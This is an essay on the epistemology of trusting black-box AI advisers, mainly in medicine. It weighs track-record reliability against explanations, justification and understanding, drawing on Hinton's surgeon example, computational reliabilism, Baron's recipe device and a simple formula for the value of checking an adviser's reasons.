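# Does Understanding Why a Decision Is Right Add to Trust Beyond the Decision-Maker's Reliability?

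## The choice between an accurate adviser and one who can explain

Patients, judges and investors often act on advice they cannot check for themselves. To decide whether to follow an adviser (here, any person or system that makes or recommends a decision), they can look at its reliability, meaning how often it is right across a stated range of cases, or ask for its reasons. Reliable human experts can usually give some of their reasons, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, has produced advisers that are often right but cannot say why. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about what such an adviser lacks. Some hold that reasons matter only as signs that the advice is right, so a good enough record makes them unnecessary. Others hold that reasons, or the understanding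 they bring, give a basis for trust that no record can replace.

### Hinton's two surgeons

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, posted a much-quoted version of this choice on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He asked readers to suppose that they have cancer and can choose either a "black box AI surgeon" that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of its patients, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they want the AI surgeon to be illegal. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* reproduces the post.

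A black box is an adviser that gets from input to decision in a way people cannot follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds models that people can follow, told Quanta Magazine (2023) that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because a company keeps it secret. Hinton's surgeon is opaque because it is too complicated, so no owner could explain it on request.

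The literal question, whether the AI surgeon should be legal, is fairly easy, because someone can think it should be and still choose the human one. Hinton also never says in the post that the human surgeon can explain anything; readers assume it. And a surgeon's cure rate depends on manual skill as well as judgement, which complicates a question about reasons. Replacing both surgeons with diagnosticians would make the problem clearer without affecting Hinton's point.

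The choice depends largely on the two percentages, and the post gives no source for them. The 90% might have come from a manufacturer, a hospital or an independent trial. Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI, replied by asking about the 10% whom the AI surgeon fails: what if its training data held too many white men, and it did consistently worse for women and Black patients? An average can hide such a difference. Suppose that four patients in five resemble the training data, and that the AI surgeon cures 95% of them but only 70% of the rest. Its overall rate is 90%, but patients in the remaining fifth would have a better chance with a human who cures 80% of both groups. Ricardo Baeza-Yates (2021), in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox"), objected on similar grounds that a rational person would not decide on an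 average without knowing how it was calculated.

Easy cases can inflate a success rate too. Rudin told the media outlet Gulan about a model that looked nearly perfect at predicting whether embryos would implant, until it turned out that the data included many cases so easy that nobody needed AI for them. Human surgeons can also inflate their rates by choosing easier patients. Their 80% is an average over many surgical teams, as *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* points out, and some of those teams may cure more than 90%. A rate also depends on the condition of the system. Vicki Boykis, who works with data, made that point in a parody quoted in *All Boxes Are Black*, where the black-box surgeon runs on software that nobody has upgraded.

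A patient may not have to choose between the two. Baeza-Yates would rather have a human surgeon with AI support. The benefit to a patient of having both available depends on how much their failures overlap. If the 10% whom the AI fails all fall within the 20% whom the human fails, the human adds nothing and the AI should operate every time. If the two groups do not overlap, a hospital could in principle cure everyone, provided it could tell in advance which patients belonged to each group. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* gives a case like this, where the AI fails on atypical tumours and the human on small ones, so a large tumour in an odd position should go to the human.

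Consulting two advisers on one case raises a different difficulty, because they will sometimes disagree. Suppose an AI and a human diagnostician judge whether tumours are malignant and are right 90% and 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and malignant and benign tumours are equally common, they will disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the AI will be right about 18 of those 26. A doctor who knows only these figures should side with the AI every time, so asking the human is no use. To do better, the doctor needs information that bears on the particular disagreement. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lists this "reconciliation problem" among the ethical problems with black boxes: clinicians who cannot follow a system's reasoning have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

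Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this choice rests on a myth, because accurate models need not be hard for people to follow. She urges developers to build understandable models from the start. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, however, notes that transparent models can struggle to match black boxes. Whether a transparent model can do as well presumably varies with the task.

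These complaints are all fair, but they are about missing information, and we can stipulate that honest outsiders measured both rates on patients just like you, that you can have only one adviser, and that nobody has a transparent model as good as the black box. Even *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* grants that you should choose the AI surgeon if the overall rates are all anyone can learn. The choice is then between ten extra cures in every hundred patients and whatever the human's reasons are worth.

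### Explanation, justification and understanding

The Prindle Institute (2020), an ethics centre, asks readers to imagine a doctor who tells a patient that she has cancer but can give no reasons when she asks why. In asking for an explanation, the patient may want any of several things, and an adviser can supply one without the others.

Suppose that a system reads a mammogram and recommends a biopsy. An explanation is an account of how or why the adviser reached its decision. Here, it might be that the system's score rose because of a tight cluster of fine white specks in one corner of the image. A justification is an account of why the decision is a good one, whatever led the adviser to it. Here, it is that tight clusters of fine, irregular specks are a recognised warning sign of early cancer, and a needle biopsy carries little risk compared with a missed tumour. A decision can be justified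 even if the adviser reached it for unrelated reasons. Perhaps the system ignored the specks and reacted to a mark left by the scanner of a hospital that sees many cancer patients. That explanation would reflect badly on the system, but the justification would still hold, because the specks are there and the woman should have the biopsy.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) builds on this gap. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which moved an agent to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act. An effective explanation needs motivating reasons, whereas a justification needs only normative ones. The paper concludes that people can trust a model that nobody can explain, provided that it is justifiable. The scanner mark is a reason to hesitate over this conclusion. I think the worry is best stated as one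 about the next patient, because a system that reacts to scanner marks will recommend biopsies for women with no specks. One justified decision does not make a model justifiable, and much depends on how many of its decisions someone has to examine before calling it justifiable.

Understanding here means grasping how a decision depends on its reasons, well enough to say what would change it. A person can hand over an explanation or a justification, but not the understanding itself. A radiologist who understands the biopsy recommendation can say that it would not hold if the specks were large, round and scattered, because such specks are usually harmless. The patient may be able to repeat the words "suspicious specks" without knowing which differences would matter. Philosophers use the word "understanding" in many ways, and this sense is close to a common one. In *Understanding as Knowledge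 of Causes*, Grimm asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it did, and sets out a prominent answer, with roots in Aristotle, that the gain is knowledge of the cause.

An explanation may give people only the feeling of understanding. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Babic and co-authors use the term "ersatz understanding" for what people get when a second program generates rationalizations for a decision that a black box has already made.

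Whether an adviser understands a decision is a separate question from whether the person being advised does. A specialist may understand why a drug suits a patient who follows the advice without understanding it, and most medicine works like this. A black-box system with no understanding can also flag a patch on a scan, and a radiologist who looks again may see at once what is wrong with it. So an argument that patients need to understand their treatment does not show that the adviser must understand it, nor does a requirement that advisers understand what they are doing give patients a right to an explanation. Human advisers do not always have the understanding that people credit them with, either. Hinton told WNYC Studios that good doctors often make a diagnosis without much reasoning, because it is just obvious to them.

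### Reliance and two kinds of trust

People rely on an adviser when they act on its advice because they expect the advice to be right. They rely on other people, machines and nature in the same way. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of a ticket seller, a microwave door and the tide. Someone can rely on a thing or a person while constantly checking them and feeling no warmth toward them. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, but they haven't agreed on what more it requires.

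The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that trust can be a settled disposition not to question. In Nguyen's example, a walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes tests each step before putting weight on it. The walker relies on the ground but does not trust it. On an ordinary path, the same person trusts the ground and walks along thinking of other things. A climber can have this attitude toward a rope, and a doctor can have it toward a diagnostic program. Nguyen offers this as one form of trust among others.

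Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which began the modern philosophical discussion, is about trust in people. It recalls the neighbours who set their day by Immanuel Kant's regular habits. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will toward them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Later writers often say that the mark of trust is the possibility of betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that this is stronger than what Baier wrote, which is that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down".

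A black box easily fits Nguyen's account of trust, but it is hard to see how it could have the good will that Baier's account requires. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reply that accounts like Baier's are too closely modelled on human psychology. On their view, an adviser is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, and a machine gets obligations from its function. A cancer-detecting program that misses ordinary tumours therefore fails to meet its obligations, even if its designers never planned for it to find them.

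### What "adds to trust" can mean

With these terms in place, the claim that reasons add to trust beyond reliability turns out to be at least three claims.

The claim that reasons add to trust can mean that they make it more probable that this particular decision is right. Suppose a patient knows that the adviser is right nine times in ten. After hearing its reasons, she might put the chance at 97% for her own case, or at 60% if the reasons mention a symptom she has never had. People who see reasons as extra evidence defend this claim. Those who think a proven record is enough agree that this meaning is the one that matters for deciding whom to follow, but they deny that reasons add much once the record is good and covers the case.

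It can also mean that reasons license a different attitude to the adviser, even if the odds do not change. Here the patient still thinks the chance is 90%, but she now relates to the adviser in some way other than betting on it. The view that an adviser owes reasons to those it advises is a claim of this kind. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) grants that a reliable black box might be as acceptable as a drug whose workings nobody knows, but still finds a loss in medicine as a relation between persons, because patients cannot get answers about their treatment. The claim needs Baier's kind of trust, or something near it. It fits rather awkwardly with Nguyen's kind, which is only a general disposition not to question. A patient with that disposition can still ask for reasons now and then, but a patient who wants reasons every time lacks it. Good answers might bring her to it,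 but so might a long run of good results.

Reasons can also be worth having for purposes other than deciding whom to trust. They may help a patient plan her life around her illness, or help a student doctor learn the trade. Some people also think understanding is worth having for itself. None of this adds to trust, so someone who thinks we should decide whom to follow by track record alone can accept all of it. It can still affect which adviser a patient should pick, if she cares enough about understanding to give up some accuracy for it.

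The view that an adviser must itself understand does not correspond to any one of these meanings, because it concerns what the adviser understands rather than what the recipient hears. One version is about probability, and holds that an adviser that understands what its decision depends on should be better at noticing when a case is unlike earlier ones. Another is about attitude, and holds that the fuller kind of trust is appropriate only towards an adviser that understands its reasons.

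Hinton's readers could easily misunderstand one another. A reader who says only the cure rate matters and one who insists on explanations may agree exactly about the odds of a cure.

Hinton's example is also dated in one respect, because its black-box surgeon gives no reasons. Nobody can fully follow how a current language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gets from a question to an answer, so it is as much a black box as Hinton's surgeon, yet it can produce fluent reasons for a diagnosis and respond to objections. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the diagnosis. Still, a patient may now have to choose between an adviser that is right 90% of the time and explains itself well, and a human who is right 80% of the time and explains no better. Anyone who preferred the human surgeon only for being able to give reasons should now prefer the more accurate adviser. Those who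 still hesitate wanted something more, perhaps that the reasons be the real ones, or that somebody take responsibility for them.

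## The view that a proven record is enough

Several philosophers think a patient may follow an adviser without hearing its reasons if she has good evidence that its advice turns out right in cases like hers. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, compares this view with a common defence of criminal trials. According to that defence, no trial procedure is perfect, but a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a single verdict is justified if the court followed that procedure.

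### Medicine without theory

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published an influential defence of the view in 2019. He begins with the old idea that real experts can explain their advice by pointing to causes. In Aristotle's example, an "empiric" has learned from experience that chicken keeps people healthy, but he cannot say why. A theorist knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. A master of medicine knows both, so he can prescribe chicken and explain why. Everyone would prefer the master. But Aristotle thought the empiric more useful than the theorist when nobody has the master's knowledge, because success in action depends on getting the particular case right.

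Structural engineers often have the master's kind of knowledge. They can say why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, because they know nearly all the forces and materials involved. London then argues that doctors are seldom in this position. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Babic and colleagues give paracetamol as another example. If patients were right to take these drugs, the evidence that the drugs worked must have been enough, since there was no good theory of how they worked.

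London then argues that a plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Other doctors believed that more chemotherapy would help women with advanced breast cancer, and gave doses so large that the patients needed transplants of their own bone marrow afterwards. Trials showed that this theory was false too, but women had already suffered from both treatments.

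So London concludes that in fields where people know little about the causes, they should judge an adviser by testing it against the alternatives. Some patients will lose their health or their lives if doctors use a less accurate model. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it brings benefits that make up for this harm. London argues that even an accurate system should go through trials against ordinary care before regulators approve it for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and that hospitals should keep checking it afterwards. A well-known pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk, and London takes this as a lesson in using systems only for the tasks that testers have validated.

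The history of mastectomy shows that a theory is no substitute for a trial, but it leaves open whether a sound explanation adds anything once the trial results are in. People who want explanations from AI rarely propose skipping the trials. London also points out that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Even so, the theories that help researchers choose those drugs may still be useful, because drugs chosen at random might fail far more often.

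Aspirin is also an easier case than a diagnostic program, because a tablet contains the same chemical in the pharmacy as it did in the trial. A program may have to process images from a scanner that its testers never used, and its answers may change unexpectedly. London's rule about keeping to validated tasks is meant to address this problem, and it works as long as somebody can tell which differences between old and new cases matter.

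### Computational reliabilism

London's argument is about medicine, but Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a general theory called computational reliabilism, which Durán first developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It belongs to a family of theories according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a woman who sees a cup on a table is justified in believing it is there because her eyesight is good, even if she knows nothing about optics. Philosophers call such theories externalist because what justifies a belief can be something the believer is unable to state. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls computational reliabilism externalist.

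In Durán and Jongsma's example, a black-box program calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable program produced it. According to the formal statement, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be right than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. Suppose two dosing programs have each given 20 correct doses out of 20, but one is right 95% of the time and the other picks blindly between two doses. The next dose has a 95% chance of being right if it comes from the first program and a 50% chance if it comes from the second. Blind picking would produce 20 correct doses in a row only about once in a million tries, so the record is good evidence that a program is not guessing, unless somebody tried a million programs and kept the best. The formal statement does not specify how reliable a system needs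 to be.

People therefore need some way to tell that a system is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four indicators. Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result holds when the model's assumptions change, look at how earlier versions succeeded or failed, and ask experts to judge the results. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives the later version of the list, in three groups: the technical soundness of the system's design, implementation and maintenance; its fit with established science and expert assessment; and the social processes through which different communities come to accept it.

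None of this requires anyone to trace how the system gets from a patient's data to a dose. Testers can compare its answers with outcomes without looking inside it. Engineers need to know how they built and maintained it, but they can know that without tracing how a huge number of learned values combined to produce one answer. Durán and Jongsma write that their theory answers the problem of opacity although it "makes no attempts to solve it".

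Acceptance by a community seems the weakest of the indicators, since surgeons accepted radical mastectomy for a long time. A record from one place may also be a poor guide to another. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

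Expert judgement raises a harder problem when it conflicts with test results. In 2016, researchers reported that a neural network could identify criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. Buijsman interprets computational reliabilism as rejecting such systems however well they score, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, accept that such a network can count as reliable but deny that anyone should trust it, because a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their rights. On Buijsman's reading, a theory can overrule a test result, which is what London warned against. Experts may be able to avoid this by using theory to choose further tests and judging the network by the new results. For example, a network could reach 95% because the photographs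 of convicts differed from the others in lighting or expression, and a sceptical expert would know to repeat the test on photographs taken with one camera in one room.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency could not justify trust in any case. Researchers often try to make a black box transparent by running a second program that shows which features of the input mattered. But the second program may itself be biased or leave out something important, and a third program brought in to check it would raise the same doubt. Durán and Pozzi conclude that people must either reach a program that humans can inspect or accept one on faith. People can also test the second program's explanations, however. If it reports that a dark spot on the scan drove the diagnosis, a tester can remove the spot and see whether the diagnosis changes. Such tests stop the regress, but trust in the explanation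 then rests on the second program's record of passing them.

The 2021 paper seems to contradict itself on transparency. Its abstract states that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but a later passage adds transparency to the list of indicators and calls it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If it were necessary, staff could not rely on the dosing program, and the main example would fail. The passage probably means that transparency is one more useful indicator. Durán's later definition of a reliable algorithm mentions formal methods, metrics, expert competence and research cultures, but not transparency.

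The more serious difficulty is that the person who has to act may not have the justification. Suppose the dosing program is reliable but a doctor has no evidence of it. On an externalist theory, her belief in the dose might still be justified, but that does little to help her decide whether to give it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that if the theory is to guide action, people need justification that is available to them, which usually requires institutions that divide up the work of checking. They add that any assessment of reliability has to consider the people who use the system and what is at stake. A defender of records can accept all of this, because a regulator's report of a good trial can give the doctor a reason to believe that the program works without explaining any single dose.

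### How much a record can prove

Much then depends on how good the trial was. A trial needs about 200 patients per adviser to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between an adviser who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time. Hospitals can manage that easily. If they also want to know whether the difference holds in a group that makes up a fifth of all patients, they need about 1,000 patients per adviser.

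Those larger trials are the reply to Crawford's worry about what an average can hide. Buijsman reports that the philosopher Maya Krishnan gave this reply in 2020, arguing that people can find discrimination by comparing a system's results across groups, and can correct much of it without being able to explain the system. That seems right for any group someone thinks to check. But a system could still do badly for a combination of traits that no tester has looked at, and an explanation might reveal that sooner.

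Rare errors are harder to rule out. After 300 cases with no serious mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about one in 100. Being equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious mistake. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, has argued that some mistakes matter far more than their frequency suggests. He thinks that if an algorithm nearly always identifies the right suspect but once gets somebody wildly wrong, that single error could be grounds for no longer calling it reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends computational reliabilism against this argument.

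The objection confuses how bad an error is with what it reveals. A wrong arrest is worse than a needless second scan, so a record ought to count the two separately, and a user can then decide how many of each to accept. Reliabilism can allow for this. But a bizarre error may also be a sign of a wider fault in the system. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the motorway. Passengers would stop trusting a human driver who did that, because a person who cannot tell the moon from a traffic light probably cannot drive. The mistake is less clear evidence about software, which can be excellent at one task and very bad at another that people find easier. Engineers who don't know why the mistake happened have to run more tests to find out how far the problem extends.

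Duede (2022) goes further and denies that past success can ground scientists' reliance on deep learning models, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI. Deep learning's general success is indeed poor evidence about a new model, just as the fact that drugs often work is poor evidence about a new drug. The case is much stronger when the model itself has done well on thousands of examples of the task at hand. Even then, the tests only help if the next example resembles those tested, and the score alone cannot guarantee that it will.

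### Baron's alien recipe device

In a 2025 exchange about trust in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that nobody needs to be able to explain an AI system to trust it in any sense that matters. Baron grants that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanations, but argues that these are the wrong kinds to have towards AI, and that the kinds that suit AI do not require explanations.

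Baron illustrated the argument in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone. Suppose you find an alien object in a field, and it gives you recipes that suit your tastes. Nobody on Earth can explain how it works, even in principle, but the recipes stay good over a long period of use. Baron thinks it would be perfectly fine to rely on the device, because you have seen enough to predict how it will behave. A medical AI is similar, since doctors can measure how accurate its diagnoses are, and how well that accuracy holds up in other countries and conditions, without knowing how it works.

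The same evidence is supposed to support what Baron calls moderate trust. One kind is Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. Baron points out that people can decide to stop questioning a tool for practical reasons, since constant questioning gets in the way of using it, and that evidence that the tool works well makes this reasonable. Another kind is giving a system authority to decide for you, as you might give a lawyer power of attorney, and expecting it to perform as its makers promised. Strong trust is closer to Baier's kind, because it depends on good will or moral commitment. Baron thinks strong trust requires an explanation, because you have to know why someone acts before you can count on their good will. But current AI systems lack the minds that good will requires, so it is a mistake to trust them in this way.

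The recipe device is an easy case for trusting a track record. You can taste every dish the same evening, you are the best judge of whether you like it, and a bad one ruins only a dinner. Suppose instead that the device recommends wild mushrooms, some of which damage the liver over twenty years. After many delicious meals, you would still know almost nothing about whether to keep eating them. Baron can fairly reply that, without feedback about the damage, you never had a sound basis for prediction. But then the example supports relying on opaque systems only where mistakes show up quickly enough for users to count them.

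A basis for prediction can also fail without any warning in the record. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that expects food every morning because the farmer has always brought it, until the day the farmer wrings its neck. The chicken had a long and perfect record to go on, but no idea why the farmer fed it. Owners of the alien device are in a similar position, because they know nothing about what it is for or whether it might change. Hospitals know more about a medical AI, including that a company built it to read scans and that its learned values stay the same until somebody updates them. This background knowledge helps make the prediction sound, although it falls far short of explaining any one diagnosis.

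Baron's remark that people can decide to stop questioning is less convincing, because people also decide to stop questioning horoscopes. The decision is reasonable only if the evidence is good, so the case for an unquestioning attitude is no stronger than the case for reliance.

Baron may concede too much by claiming that strong trust needs explainability in the engineers' sense. People usually judge a friend's good will by how the friend behaves over the years, which they can do without knowing what goes on in the friend's brain. If good will needs an explanation at all, it needs one in terms of motives, and a list of the features that influenced a neural network's output would not provide that. Baron could therefore drop the claim and still argue that AI lacks good will.

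Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*, arguing that opacity disqualifies AI systems as proper objects of trust. Robertson (2025) defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, arguing that the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan allows. Fan's title refers to trustworthiness, which is different from trust. Trust is an attitude that people have, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever they trust, and someone can reasonably trust an adviser who turns out not to deserve it. So even if the owner of the recipe device is reasonable to trust it, the device may not be trustworthy. But to reach Fan's conclusion, someone would have to show that being explainable is part of deserving trust, and not just a help in finding out who deserves it. Lithium is a problem for that claim because it deserved doctors' reliance before anyone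 could explain how it worked, and a future explanation will not make it work any better.

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) takes a more extreme position than Baron, arguing that interacting with a system as a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that being able to interpret it is neither. This cannot mean that everyone who trusts a system must try it themselves, because most patients will only ever hear about other people's tests.

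A similar dispute exists about science. Inkeri Koskinen holds that scientists must be able to trust one another, and that this requires someone who can explain, on request, how a system classified the data. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that scientists need this trust but denies that opaque systems prevent it, partly because people's own thinking is opaque too. On this view, as on Baron's, people are still the ones being trusted, and whoever vouched for the system is the person who deserves or betrays that trust.

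### Whether accuracy requires opacity

London's talk of a lethal prejudice has force only if simpler models are less accurate, and Rudin denies that they usually are. In her 2018 paper, she argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or number of previous offences. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences did about as well on data from a Florida county as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin expects such results more generally because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that people can understand at least one.

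The evidence does not show a general trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation, and considers it uncertain how strict any trade-off is. But even if the relation is weak overall, the trade-off could be steep on some tasks and absent on others. Rudin's claim is most plausible for tables of measurements. It is harder to defend for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Nobody has built a transparent model that can discuss a diagnosis as well as current language models do.

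Durán and Jongsma have two replies to Rudin, and neither is very strong. They suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI at all, but here they assume the trade-off that Rudin denies. They also argue that every explaining program needs another to explain it. That does not conflict with Rudin's view, because a model that people can read directly needs no second program.

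If Rudin is right about a task, a hospital that insists on a transparent model harms nobody, and London would have no reason to object. If she is wrong, the hospital is giving up cures. Neither result refutes the view that a record is enough, because that view is about what a patient needs before she can follow advice. The view does imply that a transparent model needs as much testing as a black box, since a model can often be wrong even when people can follow its every step.

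### Where explanations still help

People who hold this view still see some use in explanations. Baron accepts that people will rely more easily on a system if they know that somebody can explain it, and suggests that a society that insisted on understandable systems might be morally healthier, though less efficient. *When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) finds that explaining an AI's answers has some value for knowledge even when people can check those answers independently. An engineer who learns that a program has been reacting to scanner marks can retrain it, and its record will then improve.

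Sometimes no useful explanation is available. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and finds that the search can fail even when the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and wants the same thing as the listener. In the model, explainers who know more can find it harder to explain. The result comes from a simplified model, not from real conversations, but it fits the common experience of not understanding a specialist's answer to a simple question. If it also holds in practice, better methods of explanation will not remove the need for a proven record.

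Durán and Jongsma make the largest concession. They think that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its result but does not by itself justify acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at higher risk of a dangerous blood infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept that the algorithm is reliable, but they still need a justification for treating or waiting, which the baby's parents can reasonably ask to hear. The doctors can give one by comparing the risks, without being able to explain how the algorithm arrived at its warning.

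## The view that reasons are extra evidence

A patient can learn from an adviser's record how often the adviser is right about people like her, but not whether the advice is right in her own case. On the view that reasons are extra evidence, hearing the adviser's reasons can help her find out, because she or her doctor may know something about her case that the adviser missed.

Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University, describes a lending experiment in which an AI labels a borrower as high risk. Participants can buy an explanation that reveals whether the label was based on a gap in the borrower's employment. They also learn for free that the borrower spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate, although most people would assume the borrower had been dismissed. Neither fact alone gives them much reason to doubt the label. The certificate is irrelevant if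 the label was based on unpaid debts, and someone who knows only that the label was based on the gap has no reason to object to it. Someone who knows both facts can see that the label is probably wrong, even if the AI has a good record with other borrowers.

People who hold this view agree with London and Baron that advice is worth following when it is likely to be right. They differ only in thinking that there can be evidence that the advice is right besides the adviser's record.

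### What a check on reasons is worth

Suppose a doctor receives a diagnosis from an adviser, reads the reasons for it, and judges whether they are sound. Let r be the adviser's reliability. Let s be the share of wrong diagnoses whose reasons the doctor rejects, and f the share of right diagnoses whose reasons the doctor rejects. A doctor who checks reasons well has a high s and a low f.

Take r = 0.80, s = 0.80 and f = 0.05, and follow 100 diagnoses through. The adviser gets 80 right, and the doctor accepts the reasons for 76 of them and mistakenly rejects 4. The adviser gets 20 wrong, and the doctor catches 16 and misses 4. So 80 diagnoses pass the check and 76 of those are right, which is 95%. Of the 20 that fail, only 4 are right, which is 20%. In general:

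Chance that advice is right once its reasons pass = r(1 − f) / (r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − s))

The numerator is the share of all advice that is right and passes. The denominator adds the share that is wrong but passes. Hinton's black box was right 90% of the time, so an adviser who is less accurate than the black box overall is still right more than 90% of the time in the four out of five cases where the reasons pass.

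The doctor still has to do something for the other 20 patients. If she replaces rejected advice with a fallback that is right with probability b, then:

Overall accuracy = r(1 − f) + b(rf + (1 − r)s)

With the same numbers, the total is 0.76 + 0.20b. A fallback that is right 70% of the time brings the total to 90%, the same as the black box. Using the 90% black box as the fallback brings it to 94%, higher than either adviser alone. When the question has only two possible answers, the doctor does not need a second adviser. Rejected advice is wrong four times out of five, so she can choose the opposite answer whenever she rejects the advice and be right 92% of the time overall.

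These totals assume that the black box is as accurate on rejected cases as on any others, but rejected cases may well be harder. If the black box is right about only half of them, the total drops to 86%, and the hospital would do better using the black box for everybody. The two policies are equally accurate when the black box is right about 70% of the rejected cases.

The check also helps when two advisers disagree. In the earlier example, the 90% accurate AI and the 80% accurate human diagnostician disagreed about 26 tumours in every 100. If the doctor always sides with the AI, she gets 18 of those 26 right. If she sides with the human when the human's reasons pass the check and with the AI when they fail, she gets 22 right.

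The more reliable the black box, the better the doctor's check has to be. With r still at 0.80 and f at 0.05, she has to catch 88% of the wrong advice for the advice she passes to be as safe as that of a black box that is right 97% of the time. If the black box is right 99% of the time, she has to catch 96%. So as black boxes improve, fewer people will be good enough at checking to justify preferring a weaker adviser that gives reasons.

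### When reasons add nothing

If s equals f, the first formula reduces to r. Wrong advice then passes as often as right advice, so a pass is no evidence that the advice is right. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe such a case. A doctor hires a rhetorician who can invent a convincing story for any decision she makes, even a bad one. Hardly any reasons fail, so s and f are both close to zero. Her patients may feel far more confident, but if she was right 80% of the time before, she still is. Lim and colleagues fear that a language model whose job is to justify another system's decisions would be like this rhetorician. They grant that a model that pointed out the other system's mistakes would be valuable. This fits the formula, since wrong advice would then fail more often than right advice.

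Reasons can also mislead. Suppose an adviser who is right 80% of the time argues most carefully when the case is weak, so that 20% of right advice fails a doctor's check but only 5% of wrong advice does. Advice that passes is then right only 77% of the time. A check can also give some information without being useful. If 30% of wrong advice fails and 20% of right advice does, rejected advice is still right about 73% of the time, so a doctor whose fallback is right 70% of the time should follow the advice even when it fails her check.

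Some mistakes can't be detected by checking the reasons. A doctor may reason perfectly about whether a cancer will return and still be wrong, because chance plays a part. Suppose the earlier adviser, who is right 80% of the time, makes half of the errors through bad luck of this kind, with reasons as good as those behind right advice. Even if a checker catches every piece of bad reasoning, the advice that passes will be right only 89% of the time, slightly less often than the black box. Reasons should therefore be worth more in diagnosis, where the answer is already there to find, than in predicting the distant future.

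In tasks at the other extreme, the reasons prove the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. In its example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze and highlights the path. Searching the maze could take a long time, but following the highlighted path takes seconds, and if it never crosses a wall, the AI is right. The person can accept such answers and spend her effort on the mazes where the path fails, so she benefits even from an AI that is less accurate than she is. A path that fails is weaker evidence than one that works, though, because there may be another way through.

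Very few real decisions can be checked as easily as a path through a maze. Fok and Weld point out that explanations in medicine or criminal justice usually list the features that influenced the system, which rarely lets anyone verify the answer. In most of the experiments they review, people who were given explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and the person alone, so a catch rate of 80% may be optimistic.

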